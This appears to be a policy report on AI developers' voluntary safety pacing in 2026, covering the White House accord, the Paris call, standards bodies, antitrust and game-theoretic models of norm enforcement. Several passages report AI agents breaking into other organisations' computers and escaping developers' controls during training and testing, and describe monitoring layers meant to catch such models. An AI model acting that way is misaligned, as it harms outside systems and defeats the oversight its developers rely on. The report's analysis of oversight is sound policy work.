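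### A brokers' regulator as the model

In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the AI industry create its own regulator. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, he won praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the state. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. Craft guilds also had power from the state, which the Sugar Institute lacked. An AI regulator without a similar law could write equally good rules, but a developer that disliked them could leave and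 keep selling its models.

### Break-ins during testing

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during cybersecurity tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Google's incident happened in May, and the company disclosed it in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A safety failure could thus stay hidden from rivals for about four months, a long time in an industry where the leaders are often only a few months apart.

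The incidents also gave the companies a shared reputation to protect, as Three Mile Island had for nuclear operators. Some of the pressure came from the companies' own employees, who published a letter calling for a slower pace. Amodei linked to it when he made his own case.

In September 2026, Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause with OpenAI's staff and raised the possibility of coordinating it with rival developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the competitors might struggle to agree. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. It had just launched GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and demand was so heavy that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by slowing down, though that doesn't make the safety concern insincere.

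### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

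Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but have enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would have enough time to confirm that it was safe. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models did show it, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

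His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check how it trained its models and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

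Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to do the same, and acknowledged that the second step would need government help because some forms of coordination raised legal problems.

Starting with evaluators makes sense, because a company is unlikely to slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are not slowing down too. The machine makers had the same problem when neither could see the other's tests. An evaluator who works inside the company can see training that never leads to a public release, which a reviewer of finished models would miss.

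*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. The news agency ANI reported that Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Matching it would make OpenAI's pace easier to observe but would not oblige the company to slow down.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

Later in September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. TechCrunch, as cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), linked the decision to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent reached a public chatbot service from inside a training exercise. On 28 September the company also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

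OpenAI maintained that the suspension had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Customers could see that a promised model had not arrived, but not whether OpenAI had stopped training others. The suspension was also partly meant to fix a problem at OpenAI, whose agents were escaping its controls, so the company might have stopped even if it had no rivals to reassure.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

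On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month the body was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that they now planned to run the body themselves.

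People familiar with the plan hoped the authority would launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. By early December there was no sign that it had opened.

Without federal oversight, the authority would resemble Responsible Care in its early years more than FINRA. Its founders could agree on a demanding test and publish the results, but they could not make Meta or xAI take it. A founder that failed the test could leave. The plan might still be worthwhile as preparation for a law, since Congress could give legal powers to an existing body more quickly than it could create a new one.

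### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese company signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord brought Meta and xAI into an arrangement with the three companies planning the standards authority. The sixth company, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips that developers use to train their models.

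The legal publisher Mondaq sets out the accord's four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. It looks for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemicals, and for models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls as well.
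4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model in training starts probing another company's website. The monitoring software should raise an alarm, and the internal team should check that engineers have dealt with the cause. The auditor might then stage a similar attempt to see whether the alarm goes off again. If it doesn't, the auditor tells the board committee, which should order a repair.

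If the committee instead decides that the repair can wait until after the launch, the accord provides no remedy. It has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not name the auditors, set standards for their qualifications or independence, or specify how they should test. The public may never learn that an audit went badly, because the company does not have to publish the report. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

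The company chooses and pays its auditor, so it can switch to a more lenient one, as shipowners could with classification societies. The accord has no equivalent of those societies' transfer agreement, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and could adopt one.

The accord also doesn't limit what the companies may build or how fast. They took on the cost of the checks but did not agree to delay a model that fails them. That makes it a fairly weak restraint norm by this report's definition. Its text allows for something stronger: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

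Google announced Gemini 4, its new flagship model, the day after signing the accord. The Information had already reported that the release was close. The launch broke no promise, because the accord did not require anyone to hold back a model.

### The Paris call

In November six governments and ten AI companies backed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere.

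The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, to warn others early about dangers and to shut down systems that go badly wrong. They would also disclose what their most advanced models can do and follow common technical standards. The promise to shut systems down was the most demanding, because a company that switches off a popular model loses revenue immediately. It was unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments.

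Google and Meta had not signed, and neither had the American or Chinese government. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had both the Paris and the Washington promises to keep, while Google and Meta had accepted only the Washington ones. This gave Google and Meta a chance to free ride. If Anthropic or OpenAI prevented a disaster by shutting down, the whole industry would benefit, but some of the customers of the company that shut down would probably switch to Gemini during the shutdown.

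### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay. He announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said that no security incident had caused the delay, and he was willing to extend it.

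The delay was at least six weeks, which Amodei considered very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of six weeks would erase nearly half of a three-month lead, and would put a company with a one-month lead behind its closest rival.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff at Anthropic's invitation. At that speed, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. The actual delay affected the pretraining of one model, so other work could continue.

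Anthropic also planned to wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, a fourteen-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research about 12 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait would keep it out 75 percent of the time. The company could still use the previous model while it waited, so research would slow by less than these percentages.

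InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow. This may be the more important change, since a delay helps only if people use the time to make the model safer.

### The law that Amodei wanted

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) based his proposed law on five principles. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of selling it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company. A waiting period would slow AI's contribution to its own improvement, and the government could block the training or release of models whose safeguards had become too weak for their abilities.

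Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments. Only a law could bind that company. Voluntary DNA screening has the same weakness.

He also believed that voluntary restraint could spread without a law. When people accepted a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. By his account, those companies then became much more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes had a similar effect. The mechanism is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and can easily change employers. But his evidence is his own experience as a recruiter, and the mechanism can work only for practices that job candidates know about. He conceded that the effect was strongest for the leading company, which gave Anthropic a reason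 to stay ahead while it asked everyone to slow down.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies could raise that limit as safety methods improve. They argued that people could lose control even of a system with the right goals if it became too advanced for them to understand. Before a model crossed each set level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

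Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had decided on September's suspension without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. They argued that shared rules would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. They left open who would enforce the rules and what part governments would play.

They wanted to base the limit partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model splits a passage into N pieces and assigns a probability to each as it comes up. If the probabilities multiply to P for the whole passage, then

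perplexity = (1/P)^(1/N).

Lower perplexity means better prediction, but perplexity also depends on how many pieces a model splits the text into. Suppose two models each give the same short passage a total probability of 1/64. The first splits it into two pieces and has a perplexity of 8, while the second splits it into three and has a perplexity of 4. The second looks far more capable, even though both predicted the passage equally well.

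Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies' figures would be hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its products became much more capable. OpenAI proposed combining the measure with other evaluations, which would help. It also published figures for its own models, but InfoCom reports that the results come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

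### Deadlines for the accord

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the accord and set dates for parts of it. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. The Standard carried the White House's list:

- By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. It would also announce how it planned to put its internal controls in place.
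- By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same date it would aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has failed, since reporters can ask for an auditor's name on 1 January, but missing a date still carries no penalty. The auditors may also start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Each company has its own standards, so two companies could both meet the deadline with very different rules.

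The government's role in the meeting probably matters more than the dates. Officials who have publicly set a deadline would be embarrassed if companies ignored it, and the export controls in June showed that the government has ways to respond. But officials could also declare success once every company had hired somebody.

### What outsiders could check

| Step | Date in 2026 | Kind | Outside verification by early December |
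|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's self-regulator | July | Proposal | Nothing to verify |
| Employees' letter | By September | Proposal | Nothing to verify |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | September | One-company act | Amodei reports that they have started work |
| OpenAI's halt to training | September | One-company act | None known |
| Halt to GPT-6.1 Astra's rollout | September | One-company act | Customers could see that the model had not arrived |
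| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | September | Proposal | No launch known |
| White House accord and its deadlines | September and December | Shared obligation, not legally binding | None yet, as the first deadline is 31 December |
| Paris call | November | Shared obligation, with unclear enforcement | None known |
| Anthropic's training delay | November | One-company act | None known |
| Anthropic's fourteen-day wait | November | One-company act, still planned | None yet |
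| Amodei's five principles | November | Proposal | Nothing to verify |
| OpenAI's capability limit | November | Proposal | Outsiders cannot check the published perplexity figures |

METR's review of Anthropic is the most thorough outside check on any company's pace from these months, but METR measured how fast Anthropic was developing its models, not whether it later delayed one. Evaluators inside the company could determine fairly easily whether it did by checking how it used its computers between November and January.

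### Objections and replies

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics distrusted the companies' motives, while others thought the companies had offered too little.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. He worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. For example, a company that has just raised billions could easily afford a compulsory $10 million test, but the same test could keep a new competitor out of the market. The Wildberg weavers likewise put much more effort into excluding outsiders than into checking cloth.

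Amodei's November proposal answers part of this objection. Under it, government agencies or testers they license would do the testing, states could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would probably have asked for immunity from lawsuits. The objection is stronger against the Standards Authority, since three large companies would create and run it without government oversight.

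Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he raised the question of self-interest, pointing out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He did not think the industry should police itself. The share offering in November raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9 percent. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious setback. If investors reward a company for looking careful, announcing restraint becomes profitable even if little restraint follows.

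A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for a small gain. The transfer of staff also supports the company's account, because it takes resources and many people inside the company would know if it had not happened. These are good reasons to think the delay was real, but they don't show how long Anthropic would have delayed pretraining without the new safety standard.

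Supporters of a ban thought even a real delay was inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Some safety experts also thought Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei answered that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believed companies could build advanced AI safely, and promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

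Another LessWrong commenter defended this position with rough numbers. If Anthropic sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome with itself in the lead but only 60 percent with a rival in the lead, stopping unilaterally would make a good outcome less likely, even though a 20 percent chance of disaster is enormous. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but any developer that trusts itself more than its competitors can use it. If OpenAI made the same estimate with the names reversed, both companies would keep going, and at least one would be wrong about which was safer.

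## What in the AI market would strain or support a shared norm

AI developers have not yet had to keep any safety norm, including their safety promises of late 2026, through a slump like those that hit film studios in the early 1930s and shipping in the 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work while customers and investors were plentiful. While revenue grows this fast, a developer can postpone a model and still report higher sales.

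### If revenue or funding fell

A developer commits to much of its computing capacity before it knows how many customers will use it. It may build data centres or sign a multi-year contract with a cloud company, and it owes the money even if sales fall.

Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year and has $50 billion of computing and other fixed costs. Delaying a new model by three months costs it $3 billion in sales, which it can cover from its $10 billion surplus. If its revenue falls by a quarter, to $45 billion, it is $5 billion short before any delay, and the same delay raises the shortfall to $8 billion. It then has to borrow or sell shares when investors are nervous too.

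Idle computers add to the temptation to launch early. When a quarter of a developer's machines are idle, serving another customer costs little more than the electricity, so nearly all the revenue from an early launch is profit. Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels collapsed more often when a member was in financial trouble, and a struggling developer would have similar reasons to put immediate sales ahead of the industry's reputation.

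The slump would probably hit some of the developers' backers too. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If AI companies lost value, those gains would become losses, and the backers might hesitate to invest more just when a developer needed it. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income, so they could withstand a slump for longer. That difference would strain the norm, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made the more demanding promises and have less other income.

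A slump could also make restraint cheaper. Delaying a launch in a weak market gives up less revenue, and a developer with spare computers can run longer safety tests at little extra cost. A company without heavy debts might even find it a good time to slow down. The risk of abandoning restraint is greatest for a company that has to make its next debt payment.

### Rivals outside the accords

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" in August 2026. He pointed to near-weekly releases and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Both are good for customers, but if more companies can afford to build a powerful model, more of them will be companies that never promised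 restraint.

How much rivals outside the norm strain it depends on how far behind the leaders they are. If the leaders delayed each new generation of models by six weeks, a rival that started four months behind and kept up its own pace would overtake them during the third delay. The leaders would then have to stop delaying or let an unrestrained company stay ahead. In practice, the gap might close more slowly, since companies that learn by copying the leaders would have less to copy.

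Open models also make a shared norm harder to keep, because a developer cannot recall copies from its customers. By signing the Paris call, Mistral promised to shut down systems that go badly wrong, but it could not do so for models its customers have already downloaded.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may cover only some developers at first. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says the organisers did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products. He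 did accept the White House accord, which asks for much less. Fewer developers seem willing to join a norm when it demands more of them.

### Share listings, cheaper models and AI research

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Going public has mixed effects on restraint. A listed company has to tell shareholders about its main risks, which gives rivals and reporters another way to check its promises. It can also raise money without waiting to impress private investors with its next product. But its managers are likely to hold shares and watch the price. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a joint slowdown.

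Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, but the company was having a very good month. A delay that coincided with a missed sales forecast would be a better test of investors' patience.

A shared norm could come to cover fewer models even if no company abandons it, because many rules apply only above a certain amount of training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can increasingly get the same abilities from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try a question many times. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations of training might then need only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold. A norm limited to the largest training runs could therefore miss dangerous models.

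AI systems that help build their successors put more pressure on the norm. A company that skips a test and has a better model a month early can use that model to speed up work on the next one, so it may gain more than an extra month of sales. Its rivals also have less time to discover the breach before it matters.

### How quickly a breach must come to light

So far the machine makers have discovered a skipped test after one period. Now let each period be a month, and suppose the rival finds out only after *k* months. The defector earns 16 a month until then and 4 a month for ever after, instead of a steady 10. Keeping the norm is at least as good if

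10 ≥ 16(1 − δᵏ) + 4δᵏ,

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.5, where δ is now the monthly discount factor.

| Monthly discount factor | Longest detection time at which the norm holds |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months |
| 0.90 | 6 months |
| 0.80 | 3 months |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured what an AI developer gains by skipping a test, but they show how much a company's willingness to keep the norm depends on its patience. A company that could borrow at 10 percent a year and faced no other risk would have a monthly discount factor of about 0.992, and would keep the norm even if a breach took seven years to discover.

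An AI developer might be far less patient because it thinks the race will soon be over. Suppose its discount factor would otherwise be 0.95, but each month it sees a 16 percent chance that one company will gain an unbeatable lead, so that the race would last about six months on average. After that, nobody's profits depend on past restraint. The developer's effective discount factor therefore falls to about 0.80, and the longest tolerable detection time drops from thirteen months to three.

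Developers who expect AI to improve itself very quickly have the strongest reason to want a safety norm, but that expectation also makes the norm harder to sustain. Google's break-in stayed out of public view for about four months, a delay that would be harmless at a discount factor of 0.95 but too long at 0.80.

Evaluators inside the companies are the most promising way to shorten the delay in detecting a breach. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they could notice a skipped test as it happened. They would not need to catch every breach immediately. If their chance of exposing a breach were the same each month, it would have to be at least (1 − δ)/δ to sustain the norm, where δ is the discount factor. That is about 5 percent when δ is 0.95 and 25 percent when δ is 0.80.

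Exposure means that rivals find out, so an evaluator who may report only to the company's own managers could improve safety but would not reassure competitors. Some critics also doubt that evaluators will be independent. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle and publish their commitments, independent auditing will be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step.

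### Regulators, lawsuits and insurers

A government can still punish breaches that rivals detect too slowly. The European Commission has had that power under the AI Act since August 2026. According to research that Ansari cites, the Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to models that a company uses only internally. But Ansari notes that regulators have barely worked out what the Act requires in practice for internal use.

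American states are adding their own rules. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit in 2028 does little about a breach in early 2027 if developers release several generations of models in between.

As of August 2026, three states had laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group ARI. ARI objects that these laws do not ensure the frameworks are good, so a company could write a weak one and follow it fully.

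Under ARI's plan, the government would set minimum standards and could never lower the level of protection, which would stop developers from loosening their rules when a competitor catches up. Government examiners would check compliance at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market in independent AI auditors exists yet. Later, each developer could pick one accredited auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign a second, making it harder for developers to shop for a lenient inspector, as shipowners did. The plan covers only companies that have used at least 10²⁶ operations on a model and spend $100 million a year on training, so it could miss the cheaper models that worry Ansari. ARI recognises this and wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly.

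Federal officials already have some powers over broken promises. The FTC has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a developer advertised a safety test and secretly skipped it, the FTC might treat the claim as deception. That would give voluntary pledges some legal force, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

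Lawsuits by victims are a further deterrent, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company that could not pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage. The expected harm is $3 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion a year to remove the danger, although the public would be better off if it did.

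Trout thinks insurance could correct part of this if the law required it for catastrophic harm. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster can inspect the developer, charge more for bad practice or refuse cover. It could also pay for safety research, which no single developer has enough reason to fund because rivals share the benefit. Trout's proposal would bar a *pure captive*, an insurer owned by the one company it insures, because the developer would then still carry its own risk.

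Trout recommends a *mutual*, an insurer that its members own jointly. AI developers would share liability through it as nuclear operators do, but among far fewer members. Split equally, $100 billion of damage comes to about $1 billion for each of 103 reactors, or $20 billion for each of five developers. The five developers would therefore watch one another very closely, but a bill of that size could also bankrupt the careful ones. A flaw common to all their models could also cause losses for every member at once.

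Insurance has often failed to make companies safer. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. A single mutual would have no competitor to undercut, but it would still have to price a type of disaster that has never happened. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the market he wants to create, though he states that his employer did not fund the research.

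### Copying the nuclear institute or the brokers' regulator

In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argues that AI developers are hostages of one another, as nuclear operators were after Three Mile Island. American public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. Bhardwaj wants developers to test one another's models before release, share incident reports and agree on abilities that no model should have. Outside auditors would check compliance, and the state would be ready to enforce it.

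The leading AI developers face a real shared danger, and there are few enough of them for their chief executives to meet in one room. The kind of peer pressure that embarrasses the owner of a badly run nuclear reactor could also work on these executives.

The comparison between AI and nuclear power is weaker when it comes to inspections. Bhardwaj concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a reactor is harder to hide than a model's weights. Nuclear operators also kept few secrets from one another and rarely took each other's customers, whereas a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's next model might learn exactly what Google needs to beat it. Independent evaluators are therefore a better choice than rivals' staff, although they may know less about how the newest systems work.

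AI developers could copy the institute's visits and rankings in a few months. But a company with a bad ranking could leave the programme unless it had something like a reactor's licence and insurance to lose.

Compulsory membership, as in the brokers' regulator FINRA, would solve that problem. 李 reports that the White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

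The planned authority could still do useful work. Its organisers want it to support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Accreditation would fill a gap in the White House accord, which lets each company hire any auditor it likes. The organisers had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The government's testing centre already does some of this testing, though people in the industry doubt it has enough money and expertise.

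Giving such a body legal power also has risks. If the three largest developers write tests that a law later requires everyone to pass, they can favor their own models. Steel companies did something similar to makers of plastic conduit through a private electrical code that states and cities adopted. A government-appointed board and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. But if a voluntary body comes first, outsiders will have little say in its rules before a legislature adopts them.

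### Which joint measures antitrust law threatens

Antitrust law treats some kinds of safety cooperation much more harshly than others. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow development as a bare restriction on output, and would then be unlikely to accept safety as a justification. Joint spending on safety research is far easier to defend if each company decides for itself when to release its models.

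Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line. It starts from a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. An AI developer that warns its rivals about a new way of misusing models is sharing much the same kind of information. Telling them its launch date is different, because that is exactly what competitors want to know.

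| Measure | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company brings in its own evaluators | Very low, since it needs no agreement between rivals |
| Companies share attack methods, flaws and incident reports | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Companies fund safety research together | Low, if each sets its own timetable |
| Companies agree on common tests or accredit auditors | Moderate, and higher if the tests shut out competitors |
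| Companies agree on which abilities must delay a release | High, because this affects when products reach customers |
| Companies agree to limit computing power or the pace of training | Highest, because a court may see a limit on output |

The measures at the bottom of the table are the ones that would slow a race most directly.

Companies have had little official guidance on which forms of cooperation with competitors are legal. In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on the subject. They asked for comments on a replacement early in 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

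On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the other three companies' leaders having publicly approved of the essay the day it was published.

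Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since the leaders had not agreed on a speed or a date. Anthropic's later delay looks like a decision it made alone. The suit could still make executives more careful about what they say to one another. The plaintiffs object to competitors acting without an exemption from antitrust law, but not to the companies asking for one, as Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) notes.

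### Whether developers need an exemption

The developers disagree about whether they should get an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, did not want a small group of companies to write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

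Ferguson more or less agreed with Gomez. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would then let existing companies stop competing with each other. He called this his personal opinion, so it is not a formal FTC position, but he would help decide whether to bring a case.

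Other officials were less hostile to cooperation but no more supportive of an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate work on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Two of the previous administration's enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also thought existing law was enough, which is unusual agreement given how differently the two administrations view business.

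In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently challenge a plan. One expert warned against letting officials weigh lost competition against safety at all, because the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers arguably forbids it. The Chamber is a business lobby and its article does not name the respondents, but their answers match what the officials said.

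Much of this disagreement comes from people talking about different plans. Lehane is probably right that companies can discuss attacks and testing methods without a waiver, but companies that want to agree on a maximum pace need more legal protection. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would give such a plan limited protection, since customers and state governments could still sue. Courts might consider the letter but would not have to follow it.

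A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. Until Congress passes one, developers could share only summaries, as the maple flooring makers did in the 1920s. Each developer could publish its own safety limits and have an independent evaluator announce whether it had stayed within them. Rivals would learn of a breach quickly without seeing anyone's launch plans, and no company would have to promise another that it would slow down.
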